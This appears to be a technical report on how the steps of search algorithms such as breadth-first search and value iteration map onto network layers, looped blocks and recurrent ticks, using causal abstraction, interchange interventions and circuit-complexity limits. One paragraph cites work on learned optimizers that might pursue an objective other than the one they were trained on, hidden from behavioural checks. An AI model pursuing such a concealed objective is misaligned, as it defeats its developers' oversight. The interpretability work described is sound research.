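# How the steps of a search algorithm map onto network layers and recurrent timesteps

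## Search steps, layers and recurrent timesteps

A search algorithm looks for the solution to a problem, such as a route through a maze, by repeating one operation, with each repetition counting as a step, and keeping a record of what it has found so far. An artificial neural network also computes in stages. Its input passes through a series of layers, or several times through the same layers, and each pass changes the numbers the network holds. Networks can be trained to solve mazes and similar puzzles well, and some researchers claim that some of them do so by running a search algorithm internally. Anyone who makes that claim has to specify which stage of the network performs which step of the algorithm, which is called a mapping.

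### Search as a repeated update

Many search algorithms fit one formula:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, x)

Here x is the problem, for instance a plan of the maze. The state sₜ is whatever the algorithm has to remember after step t, and F is the rule that turns one state into the next. The rule and the problem stay the same throughout, so all the progress is stored in the state.

Breadth-first search is the simplest case. It works on a graph, a set of points (vertices) with edges joining some pairs of them, and finds every vertex connected by a path to a chosen starting vertex. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained networks to imitate classical graph algorithms, and they expressed breadth-first search as an update to one bit per vertex. At first only the starting vertex has a 1. In each step, a vertex gets a 1 if it already had one or if an edge leads to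 it from a vertex that had one. After t steps, the vertices with a 1 are exactly those within t edges of the start. The vertices added in the latest step are the search frontier.

What counts as one step depends partly on how the algorithm is described. A textbook program for breadth-first search usually takes vertices from a queue one by one, whereas the version above handles a whole frontier at once. Depth-first search follows one branch until it fails and then backs up, so it moves to a single vertex at a time, and its state has to include the vertices already visited. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) note in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a network that runs this algorithm exactly on a graph of N vertices must distinguish 2ᴺ possible visited sets, which takes at least N bits.

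Value iteration solves a different problem: which move to make when moves earn rewards. It keeps a number for every position v, the value, which estimates how much reward an agent can still collect from there. Each step recomputes all the values:

Vₜ₊₁(v) = maxₐ [ R(v, a) + γ Σ P(v′ | v, a) Vₜ(v′) ]

R(v, a) is the reward for taking action a at position v, P(v′ | v, a) is the chance that the action leads to position v′, and the sum runs over all positions v′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a maze an action leads only to an adjacent square, so the formula recomputes each position's value from the values of its neighbours. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) explains that the values approach the optimal ones as the number of steps grows, and that comparing actions then gives the best move.

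The running example is a row of ten vertices, numbered 1 to 10, with an undirected edge between each vertex and the next, so the two ends are nine edges apart. Breadth-first search starts from vertex 1. For value iteration, moving from vertex 9 to vertex 10 gives a reward of 1 and ends the walk. All other moves give zero reward, all values start at zero, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| After step | Set that breadth-first search has reached | Frontier | Non-zero values in value iteration |
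|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {1} | 1 | none |
| 1 | {1, 2} | 2 | vertex 9: 1 |
| 2 | {1, 2, 3} | 3 | vertex 8: 0.9; vertex 9: 1 |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 4 | vertex 7: 0.81; vertex 8: 0.9; vertex 9: 1 |
| 9 | all ten vertices | 10 | vertices 1 to 9, from about 0.43 up to 1 |

Both algorithms need nine steps to connect the two ends, but they cross the chain in opposite directions. A network that correctly reports a path from vertex 1 to vertex 10 could be running either algorithm or doing something else. Its final answer would be the same in each case, and only its intermediate states would differ.

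### Layers, attention and the residual stream

A layer is one stage of a network's forward pass, the computation from input to output. Each layer has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* and that now underlies large language models. A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of words or, for a graph problem, the names of vertices. Ma and Sojoudi's prompts use three tokens for each edge (its source, its target and a marker). The tokens after the edge list name the search's target and starting vertex.

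The network turns every token into a vector, 512 numbers long in the basic model of 2017. Each layer of the encoder, the part that processes the input, then applies attention followed by a small feed-forward network. For attention, the layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector (this value is unrelated to value iteration). It compares each token's query with the tokens' keys, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. The layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel; the basic model had eight. The feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately.

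Whether a search has reached vertex 4 of the chain depends on whether it had reached vertex 3. If the network keeps these two facts at different tokens, the feed-forward part cannot combine them, so attention has to carry the information across. But attention is not restricted by distance in the graph. Within one layer, a token can draw on any other token that the design allows it to attend to, so the architecture does not limit the search to advancing one edge per layer.

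The output of a layer does not replace its input. The layer adds an update to it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Uₗ(hₗ)

where hₗ stands for all the token vectors on entry to layer l and Uₗ for the update that the layer computes. (The formula leaves out a rescaling operation that most transformers also contain.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It equals the original token vectors plus the outputs of all layers so far. Layers communicate through it: each one reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes its result back by addition.

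The residual stream is the obvious place to look for the state of a search, but the state can be hard to identify there. Information persists in the stream until a later layer removes it, so layer 2 may have computed a reached set that is still present after layer 6. Layers can also write into separate subspaces, so the stream may hold the sets from several search steps at once. The stream will usually not contain one number per vertex to inspect, because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, does not change the model's behavior.

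The designer fixes the number of layers before training. The 2017 transformer encoder had six, and GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has 96. A chain of ten vertices and a chain of a thousand pass through the same number of layers, although breadth-first search needs nine steps to cross the first and 999 to cross the second. A network that uses one layer per step must therefore fail when the search needs more steps than the network has layers.

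### Loops, timesteps and ticks

One way to get around a fixed depth is to reuse the same weights. A looped transformer has a block of one or more layers and feeds the block's output back in as its input. Each application of the block is a loop. With L layers in the block and R loops, the input passes through R × L layers. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) calls this product the effective depth. The number of weights stays that of a single block, but more loops take more time because each loop needs the output of the one before it.

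A loop is thus a larger unit than a layer whenever the block has more than one layer. The order in which blocks are applied can also vary. A network that uses blocks A and B three times each can run through the whole stack repeatedly, as ABABAB, or finish with one block before starting the next, as AAABBB. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) points out that the two arrangements can have the same weights and the same number of block evaluations but still be different computations. In this report, a loop of a network with several blocks means one pass through the whole stack unless stated otherwise.

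Designers can fix the number of loops for training or vary it. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) compares models that ran every block twice with models for which the training procedure drew the number at random, from 1 to 6 or from 2 to 4. After training, a user can run more loops without adding weights. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) built looped convolutional networks, in which each position computes its next value from a small patch around it. Their repeated block had four layers. In the version for strings of bits, one layer came before the block and three came after it, so ten repetitions gave an effective depth of 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44, and each further repetition added four.

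Recurrent networks, which are older than transformers, also reuse their weights, but the classic form reads its input one element at a time. At timestep t, the network computes its hidden state from the hidden state at t − 1 and the element at position t, so the length of the input determines the number of timesteps. A looped transformer, by contrast, receives the whole problem at the start.

Some recurrent networks combine the two schemes. The best-studied example in research on learned search plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Before every move, the network updates itself several times on the same view of the board, and each update is called a tick. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a version with three layers and three ticks per move, which makes nine layer updates in sequence. The architecture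 fixes the number of updates per move, but the number of moves depends on the puzzle and on how the agent plays. Because the hidden state carries over from one move to the next, a plan can keep developing across moves.

### Which part of the network holds the state?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, write the loop of a looped transformer as hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ, e), where e is the embedded input, which some of their models receive again at every loop. This has the same form as sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, x), so loop t might perform step t. According to Zhang and colleagues, training recipes, halting rules and interpretability work rely on the assumption that it does, which they set out to test. The general question is which part of the network, if any, holds the algorithm's state after step t. For the chain, the question is where the set {1, 2, 3, 4} is and whether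 the network computed {1, 2, 3} before it.

Mapping search onto a network's computation matters for AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They worry that training might unintentionally produce such a system, with an objective other than the one its developers trained it on. Researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether this has happened, because the definition depends on the algorithm inside the system. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle but does no search. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Sokoban agents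 that play better when given extra computation appear to plan, but complicated learned heuristics might produce the same behaviour. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to find the intermediate states of a search inside the network, which requires a hypothesis about where each of them should be. Even a successful mapping would leave part of the safety question open, because Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for the coherent but unsafe objectives that concern them.

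Some networks are designed so that each step of the algorithm corresponds to one application of a layer. The value iteration network of Tamar and colleagues contains a convolutional layer with one channel per action. The layer combines the rewards with the current values of neighbouring positions, and a maximum over the channels then gives the new values. Applying this K times performs K steps of value iteration, so Vₜ is the output of the t-th application. The designers chose K in proportion to the size of the maze so that information from the goal could reach every square. The network still learns its own rewards and transitions, which need not match those of the real task. Veličković and colleagues instead trained their network to match the classical algorithm's values at every step.

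Training on final answers alone gives no such assurance. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) argue in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* that this training objective does not specify the intermediate states, and that sharing weights does not force every loop to do the same thing, because each loop starts from a different hidden state. On cycles of ten vertices, the answers they decoded from one trained model advanced mostly one vertex per loop in some walks and mostly two in others. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), two layers are enough for distances of up to nine edges, the full length of the chain, so most of the nine search steps have no layer of their own. Conversely, *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks that carry out an algorithm as operations on single bits, so one step of the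 algorithm may take several iterations of the network.

A good fit between an algorithm and an architecture is some reason to expect one mapping over another. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (2019) introduced a measure of this fit, algorithmic alignment, and argued that a network needs fewer examples when its parts only have to learn simple steps of the algorithm. Alignment concerns what a network can learn easily, so showing that a particular trained network did learn the algorithm requires examining that network. The usual standard of proof is causal abstraction, which requires that changing the network's state at the place that supposedly holds sₜ has the same effect as changing sₜ in the algorithm.

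## What it means to map algorithm steps onto parts of a network

Causal abstraction describes both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from other variables. In a network, the variables are the numbers that the layers produce, and the weights determine the rules. In breadth-first search, the variables are the problem x and the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the same update rule F computes every state after s₀. A researcher can intervene on either model by setting some variables to chosen values and letting the rules for the other variables run as before.

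In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues worked out when two causal models with different amounts of detail make consistent predictions about the effects of interventions. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended that work and applied it to neural networks. Their definition gives precise criteria for a mapping from search steps to layers.

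### The formal definition

A mapping, which Geiger and colleagues call an alignment, divides the network's variables into non-overlapping cells. Each algorithm variable A has its own cell Πₐ, containing at least one network variable. One extra cell, Π⊥, holds the variables the mapping ignores. Each Πₐ comes with a function πₐ that converts the values in the cell into a value of A. Suppose a network keeps one number for each vertex of the ten-vertex chain, at that vertex's token. The cell for s₃ could contain those ten numbers after layer 3, and its function could return the set of vertices whose number exceeds 0.5. The function may be undefined for some combinations of numbers, but it must be able to produce every value of A. The definition doesn't limit the function's complexity, so a mapping can succeed more because of an ingenious function than because of what the network computes.

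Together these functions turn a complete record of what the network computed into a complete record of a run of the algorithm. Call this translation τ. The mapping also translates interventions. An intervention i that fixes whole cells of the network corresponds to an intervention ω(i) that fixes the matching variables of the algorithm, while one that fixes half a cell usually corresponds to nothing. The algorithm H is a constructive abstraction of the network L if, for every network intervention i that has a counterpart j = ω(i),

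τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(Hⱼ)

Here Lᵢ is the network under intervention i, Hⱼ is the algorithm under intervention j, and Solve gives the values of all variables once the rules have run. A researcher can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both procedures must give the same result. Matching states on undisturbed runs is the special case in which the researcher sets only the input.

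Search complicates the mapping because every update F(sₜ, x) depends on the problem x as well as the state sₜ. Suppose a researcher takes the entire residual stream after layer 3 as the cell for s₃ and replaces it with the stream from another input. This also replaces the edge list, so the network finishes solving the other problem, whatever algorithm it uses. The cell should therefore contain only the part of the stream that carries the search state and exclude any copy of the edge list that later layers use.

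### Three operations and what they do to time

Geiger and colleagues prove that every mapping amounts to three operations in sequence. Marginalization deletes the ignored variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. Variable merge combines the variables in each cell into a single variable whose value is the list of their values. Value merge then treats some of those values as the same.

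Marginalization removes steps from a description. If the mapping ignores everything that layer 5 computes, the description goes directly from layer 4 to layer 6. Deleting s₁ and s₂ from breadth-first search likewise leaves a rule that computes s₃ directly from s₀ by adding every vertex within three edges. Because these abstractions can be composed, a network that maps onto the full search also maps onto the shortened one. A network that maps onto the shortened search may not map onto the full one, since it might add all those vertices in a single layer without forming s₁ or s₂.

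Variable merge can make one algorithm step span several layers. If the cell for s₃ contains numbers from layers 5 and 6, the two layers count as one step, and the description omits their order.

Value merge simplifies the state, for instance by turning ten real numbers into a set of vertices. It can also destroy causal information, as Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate with blood cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, one harmful to the heart and one protective, so two diets can raise the total equally but have opposite effects on heart disease. Experiments on total cholesterol did give conflicting results. Replacing the reached set with its size would lose causal information in the same way, because {1, 2, 3, 4} and {6, 7, 8, 9} both have four members but only the second leads to vertex 10 in the next step.

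### Bubble sort: merging a whole run

The three operations can also remove time altogether, as Geiger and colleagues show with bubble sort. This algorithm makes repeated passes through a list, comparing neighbours from left to right and swapping each pair that is in the wrong order, so the largest number so far moves right. The list 4, 3, 1, 2 becomes 3, 1, 2, 4 after one pass and 1, 2, 3, 4 after two. A third pass changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. The causal model has infinitely many variables, to allow for lists of any length and any number of passes. For each pass and position, variables represent an entry of the partly sorted list, the number being moved right and the outcome of a comparison.

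Geiger and colleagues first marginalize the travelling numbers and the comparisons. One row of list entries per pass remains, so a whole pass is now a single step. If the list before the pass is a₁, a₂, and so on, then every position i except the last holds afterwards

min(aᵢ₊₁, max(a₁, …, aᵢ))

and the last position holds the maximum. (The recursion printed in the paper differs from this and fails on some lists. For 4, 1, 3 it puts 1 in the second position, where bubble sort puts 3.)

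Next they merge the passes, separately for each position. In the example, the variable for the first position now has the value 3, 1, 1, 1, … and the variable for the second has 1, 2, 2, 2, …. Each of these variables has entries that depend on earlier entries in the other, so a model that ran strictly forward is now cyclic. It still contains the whole run, because each variable stores its full history. The last operation, a value merge, discards that history by replacing each sequence with the number it settles on. The resulting model takes an unsorted list and returns the sorted list as its equilibrium.

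The equilibrium model leaves out the number of passes and everything that distinguishes bubble sort from other ways of sorting. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2014) likewise notes that physical systems that settle into an equilibrium can have identical causal models despite different dynamics. The equilibrium model also can't represent interventions in the middle of a run. In the full model, a researcher can overwrite the list after the second pass and work out what follows, but the equilibrium model has no variable for that list.

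Merging the steps of a search can even allow a wrong answer. If all steps of breadth-first search on the chain are merged, each vertex has a single bit, which must be 1 exactly when the vertex is the starting vertex or has a neighbour with a 1. If the chain is then cut between vertices 5 and 6 and the search starts from vertex 1, vertices 6 to 10 should all have a 0. But giving all five a 1 also satisfies the condition, because each then has a neighbour with a 1. The stepwise search avoids this false solution only because it begins with zeros, which the merged equations don't specify. Rubenstein and colleagues exclude such models by requiring exactly one solution under every intervention they allow.

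If a looped network settles on the correct reached set, its equilibrium matches the search algorithm's result, but this doesn't establish how many steps of the algorithm each loop performs.

### Which orders are possible

If the steps stay separate, the commuting condition limits where they can sit. Suppose that a mapping satisfies the condition, and that changing sₜ changes sₜ₊₁ in the algorithm. The matching intervention on the network overwrites the cell for sₜ. The cell for sₜ₊₁ must then translate into the new value, so at least one number in it has to change. In a feedforward network, a change in one layer affects only later layers. Nothing outside the overwritten cell can respond at or before that cell's earliest layer. Hence

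earliest layer in the cell for sₜ < latest layer in the cell for sₜ₊₁

At least part of the cell for sₜ₊₁ must lie after the earliest layer of the cell for sₜ. The same holds for looped and recurrent networks if each loop or tick counts as another set of layers. In *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, Schooltink and Zennaro (2024) prove a general link of this kind between abstraction and structure, showing that constructive abstractions are equivalent to graphs whose nodes are clusters of the detailed model's variables.

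If every cell occupies a single layer, the inequality requires each state to be in a later layer than the state before it. A network with fewer layers than the search has steps cannot hold all the states this way, so the mapping must drop some.

Cells that span several layers can be arranged in more ways, but interventions on two cells at once restrict the arrangement. Suppose a researcher changes s₁ while holding s₂ at its original value. In the algorithm, s₃ then keeps its original value, although it would have changed if s₂ had been allowed to change with s₁. The network can reproduce this difference only if some variable in the cell for s₂ receives information from the cell for s₁ and passes it to the cell for s₃. Three successive states therefore need at least three different layers, however many layers each cell spans.

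Any number of idle layers can still separate two steps. The cell for s₃ can include a layer after the whole cell for s₄, as long as the part of s₃'s cell that feeds s₄ comes earlier. Computations that do not depend on each other can come in any order. In a search from both ends of the chain, for example, a network could finish growing one reached set before starting on the other, even if a textbook program alternates between them. Breadth-first search also has some of this freedom if the algorithm has a separate variable for each vertex and step, because a vertex's bit depends only on its own previous bit and those of its neighbours. The network could then be at step 4 near one end of the chain while still at step 1 near the other. A monotone mapping, in which later steps never sit at earlier layers than earlier steps do, therefore has to be assumed in addition to causal abstraction.

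### Two mappings for the chain

Let rᵥ be the number that a transformer keeps for vertex v in the residual stream at that vertex's token, and let a vertex count as reached when its number exceeds 0.5. Two possible mappings for the nine steps across the chain are:

| Algorithm variable | Value on the chain | Cell with one layer per step | Cell with two layers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | edges and starting vertex | input tokens | input tokens |
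| s₀ | {1} | r₁ to r₁₀ before layer 1 | r₁ to r₁₀ before layer 1 |
| s₁ | {1, 2} | the same numbers after layer 1 | the same numbers after layer 2 |
| s₂ | {1, 2, 3} | after layer 2 | after layer 4 |
| s₃ | {1, 2, 3, 4} | after layer 3 | after layer 6 |
| s₉ | all ten vertices | after layer 9 | after layer 18 |
| ignored | – | the rest of the stream and the inner workings of each layer | the same, plus r₁ to r₁₀ after every odd layer |

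Two layers per step would make sense if, for example, one layer added up the numbers of each vertex's neighbours and the next turned the sum into a 0 or a 1. The mapping in the table marginalizes the half-finished sums, meaning it leaves them out. A researcher could instead merge them into the cells, so that the cell for s₃ would cover layers 5 and 6. An intervention on s₃ would then have to overwrite the numbers after both layers.

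An 18-layer network could also answer correctly without following the two-layer mapping, by extending the reached set by one edge per layer and finishing the search at layer 9.

### Interchange interventions and their accuracy

A researcher who intervenes on a cell needs values that the mapping can translate, which arbitrary numbers may not be. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, takes the values from a real run. The researcher runs the network on a source input, records the cell's values, and then runs the network on a base input with the recorded values replacing the cell's own. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives the expected output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

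In the chain example, the base input lacks the edge between 5 and 6, and the question is whether a path leads from 1 to 10. The answer is no. If we replace s₃ with its value from a run on the intact chain that also starts at vertex 1, the answer should stay no, because both runs have reached {1, 2, 3, 4} by then. If the cell already contained the verdict "reachable", the swap would change the answer to yes. If we instead take s₃ from a run on the intact chain that starts at vertex 6, its value is {3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9}. This set leads to vertex 10 in the next step even in the broken chain, so the answer should become yes.

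The same swaps can reveal that a researcher has assumed the wrong number of layers per step. Suppose the 18-layer network completes one step per layer, but a researcher assigns s₃ to layer 6. When the source is the intact chain starting from vertex 1, the recorded numbers represent {1, …, 7}, which already extends past the gap. The network then continues to vertex 10 and answers yes, while the algorithm answers no.

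Researchers often define the translation function for an intermediate cell by labeling each recorded state with the value that the algorithm's variable has on the same input, rather than writing the function by hand. Geiger and colleagues point out that this can fail because two inputs may produce the same internal state even though the algorithm's variable differs between them. No function can translate one state into two values, so the abstraction does not hold for that mapping. The wrongly mapped 18-layer network has this problem. On the intact chain, a search from vertex 5 and a search from vertex 6 have both reached all ten vertices by layer 6, so the ten numbers can be identical, but s₃ is {2, …, 8} for one search and {3, …, 9} for the other. Trained networks seldom produce exactly the same vector twice, so in them the conflict would more likely appear as nearly identical states with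 different labels.

High accuracy can be weak evidence if the swaps are easy. When source and base are the same input, the measure is just ordinary task accuracy. Swaps that leave the algorithm's answer unchanged are nearly as easy, because a network can often pass them even if the cell has no effect on its output. A useful set of swaps therefore includes many that change the expected answer.

A low accuracy can also mislead if the cell uses the wrong coordinates. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of a network that reports whether two inputs are both true. Its two hidden numbers are the inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers all four input pairs correctly. A researcher might assign one hidden number to each input, take (false, true) as the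 base, and swap in the first hidden number from (true, true). The algorithm then gives true, but the network outputs about −0.26, which counts as false. If the researcher first rotates the hidden numbers back by 20 degrees, each coordinate equals one input and the network agrees with the algorithm on every swap. This matters for transformers, whose residual stream has no preferred coordinates.

The same paper introduces distributed alignment search, which learns a suitable rotation by gradient descent. With it, Geiger, Wu and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on a network trained to decide, given two pairs of objects, whether both pairs match or both differ. They also reached 100% on a language model, for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer inspection showed that the cell aligned with this variable held the identities of the two words,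 from which the network could work out the relation later. In a search, a cell that passes every test for s₄ might likewise hold s₃ and the edges needed to extend it, in which case the mapping would place s₄ one step before the network computes it.

### Pauses and skips in program verification

Computer scientists encountered the problem of unequal steps when they tried to prove that a detailed program correctly implements a simpler specification. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) study functions that translate each state of the implementation into a state of the specification. Every implementation step must translate into either a step that the specification allows or no change, which they call stuttering. The two-layer mapping for the chain fits this scheme if the states before and after each odd layer translate into the same set.

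An implementation that takes fewer steps than its specification is harder to map onto it. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a clock that displays hours and minutes but hides the seconds. If the specification advances by one second per step and the implementation by ten, the display behaves identically. But no refinement mapping exists, because the implementation changes the minute every six steps, while the specification requires 59 hidden steps between changes. Abadi and Lamport solve this by adding an auxiliary variable that slows the implementation down without affecting its visible behaviour.

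This remedy does not work for causal abstraction. A variable that has no influence on behaviour cannot stand for s₁, because overwriting s₁ in a search changes what follows. If a layer goes directly from s₀ to s₃, the researcher has to remove s₁ and s₂ from the algorithm.

Jain and Manolios (2015), in *Skipping Refinement*, instead change the standard of correctness so that an implementation may skip specification steps. In their main example, the specification of an event simulator advances the time by one unit whenever nothing is due, while the implementation jumps to the next event. To match two runs, they cut each into segments, and every state in an implementation segment must correspond to the first state of the matching specification segment. The other states in that specification segment are skipped. If each layer of a network covered three edges, the breadth-first search states s₀,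 s₁ and s₂ would form one segment and s₃, s₄ and s₅ the next. In the systems they verify, the maximum skip length is known in advance. For instance, a memory controller cannot combine more requests than its buffer holds. Nobody sets such a limit when training a network, so researchers have to establish by theory or experiment how many search steps one layer can cover.

Both kinds of refinement let the implementation pause, and skipping refinement also lets it jump ahead, but neither lets it go through the specification's states in reverse. They are stricter than causal abstraction in this respect but weaker in another, because they compare only ordinary runs, without intervening on internal states. For example, a network could write the correct reached set into a part of the residual stream that no later layer reads, and compute its answer some other way. The sequence of sets would satisfy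 a refinement mapping, but swapping one of them would not change the output.

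## One step per layer, and the limit that fixed depth sets

The simplest mapping gives each search step its own layer, in order. Value iteration networks use this mapping by design, applying one convolutional layer K times to perform K updates. The kernels cover 3 × 3 squares, so a square's new value depends only on its own old value and those of its eight neighbours. After K applications, it can depend only on squares up to K steps away.

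On the ten-vertex chain, value iteration gives vertex 1 a non-zero value only in the ninth step. A network that ran exactly these updates eight times would score every move from vertex 1 at zero, so its scores would not favor moving toward the reward. In one set of experiments, Tamar and colleagues therefore applied the update 10 times for 8 × 8 maps and 20 times for 16 × 16 maps.

They also trained networks to imitate shortest paths among random obstacles, and tested them on new maps. On 8 × 8 maps the value iteration network reached the goal in 99.6% of cases and an ordinary five-layer convolutional network in 97.9%. On 28 × 28 maps the figures were 97% and 74.2%. A third network had a filter in its first layer that spanned the whole map, so information from the goal could reach every square at once, but it reached the goal in only 76.6% of cases. In this experiment, at least, passing information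 across the whole map in one layer did not make up for the missing iterations.

The mapping does not require shared weights. Tamar and colleagues also trained a version with separate weights for each of the K applications. Its success rate on 16 × 16 maps was 95.6%, compared with 99.3% for the shared version. With a fifth of the training data, the rates fell to 91.9% and 98.2%. They attribute the gap to the unshared version having many more weights to learn, although it could perform the same computation.

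### Mazes with paths of more than a thousand moves

Raising K in proportion to the side of the map works when obstacles are scattered, but the corridors of a maze can make the shortest path far longer than the side. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used 100 × 100 mazes with shortest paths of up to 1,800 moves. The original value iteration network's success rate dropped to zero in 35 × 35 mazes once the path exceeded 60 moves, and extra layers brought no clear improvement.

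Wang and colleagues made two main changes. First, their network uses the map to compute separate transition weights for every square. The original network uses the same weights everywhere, so it cannot represent a move that a wall blocks in one place but not in another, and has to discourage such moves by giving walls a negative reward. Second, they also applied the training loss to the outputs of intermediate layers, because the error signal tends to fade or explode on its way back through thousands of layers. They did this only for layers at least as deep as the number of moves in the shortest path, so in a maze with a 200-move shortest path, the loss did not include the output of layer 150.

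| Shortest path in a 100 × 100 maze | Original network | Best earlier network | New network, 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 600 moves | 45% | 76% | 99.98% |
| 600 to 1,200 moves | 0% | 0% | 99.6% |
| 1,200 to 1,800 moves | 0% | 0% | 88.7% |

The 5,000 layers share their weights, so they are loops in this report's terms. Depth was necessary for these results, because 600 layers did much better than 300 layers on paths of 300 moves. But it was not sufficient. The original network did no better with 5,000 layers than with 600, and the new one still failed on about a ninth of the longest paths.

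Another result fits the one-step mapping well. When Wang and colleagues graded every layer regardless of path length, the network performed worse than with no intermediate grades. If information travels one square per layer, layer 100 cannot contain the route to a goal 200 moves away, so grading it only disrupts training. This evidence is indirect because it comes from success rates, not from interventions on the values at a particular layer.

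### What a fixed number of transformer layers can compute

The distance argument does not apply to transformers, because attention can move information between any two tokens within one layer. The difficulty comes from arbitrary graphs, where the network has to determine which edges continue which, and not from path length alone. If the vertices of a chain always come in the same order and only neighbours can share an edge, then vertex 1 reaches vertex 10 exactly when all nine edges are present, and a single layer can count them.

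To find the limits of transformers, theorists compare them with circuits made of simple gates. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1 (or, in another version, at most k). A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth is the same for every input size and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. It includes adding up or sorting a long list of numbers. Theorists usually also require uniformity, which means that one program with very little memory can produce the circuit for each input size. Otherwise the circuits could have answers built into their wiring that no program can compute.

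Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in uniform TC⁰ if each number in the network has at most a constant multiple of log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. That is enough to store the position of any token, but on long inputs it is far too little to store the whole input in one token's vector. Real models are more limited still, since they use 16 or 32 bits per number however long the input is.

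The proof turns each transformer layer into a constant-depth circuit. Each query, key or feed-forward output depends on a few short numbers. If these take up c log₂ n bits in total, they have only 2^(c log₂ n) = nᶜ possible combinations, and a shallow circuit can contain a table of all the answers. Attention also needs sums over all n tokens, which threshold gates can compute in constant depth. Stacking a fixed number of transformer layers still gives a constant-depth circuit. The limit follows from the same parallelism that makes transformers fast to train, and Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel architecture will have a similar limit.

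Deciding whether two vertices of an undirected graph are connected is probably outside TC⁰. A program can do it with memory proportional to log n, enough for a fixed number of pointers into the graph. The problems solvable with this much memory form the class L, which contains uniform TC⁰. Connectivity is one of the hardest problems in L, because a simple translation turns every other problem in L into a connectivity question. If TC⁰ ≠ L, as most complexity theorists expect but no one has proved, then connectivity lies outside TC⁰, and no transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision can decide it for graphs of every size. Reachability in directed graphs is at least as hard, because it is complete for NL, a class that contains L.

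For some searches, the limit can be proved without relying on a conjecture. In general planning problems, a short list of rules describes the possible states and moves, and these rules can define exponentially many states. Such problems are complete for the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. That class is provably larger than L, so Merrill and Sabharwal include AI planning among the problems that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve exactly.

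### Have the proofs of late 2026 removed the condition?

In October and November 2026, AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory, some of them close to the question of whether TC⁰ is smaller than L. One of the October proofs listed in *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) shows that randomness adds nothing to computation with logarithmic memory. This means that L equals two classes that might have been larger, but it has no bearing on whether TC⁰, which is contained in L, is smaller.

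The November proof of VP ≠ VNP gives a lower bound on circuits, but Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that it concerns circuits that add and multiply, which cannot efficiently compute the permanent of a matrix. The proof does not cover threshold gates or reachability. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not remove the condition, because connectivity is in P.

So none of these results separates L from TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* why unconditional limits are so hard to prove. A lower bound for the transformers they call encoders, in which every token can attend to every other, would imply a lower bound for a kind of constant-depth circuit on which the usual proof techniques fail.

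A recent result also gives some reason to keep the condition. In October an AI-generated proof refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Researchers had used this hypothesis since 1999 to derive that many other problems are hard. The refutation does not weaken the case for TC⁰ ≠ L, which is a different conjecture, but it shows that an assumption can be false even after long use.

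### Doubling the distance with every loop

If depth can grow with the graph, it does not have to grow as fast as the longest path. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can decide connectivity on a directed or undirected graph with n vertices by repeating a two-layer block log₂ n times, rounded up. Seventeen layers before the repeated block prepare the input, and one layer after it outputs the answer.

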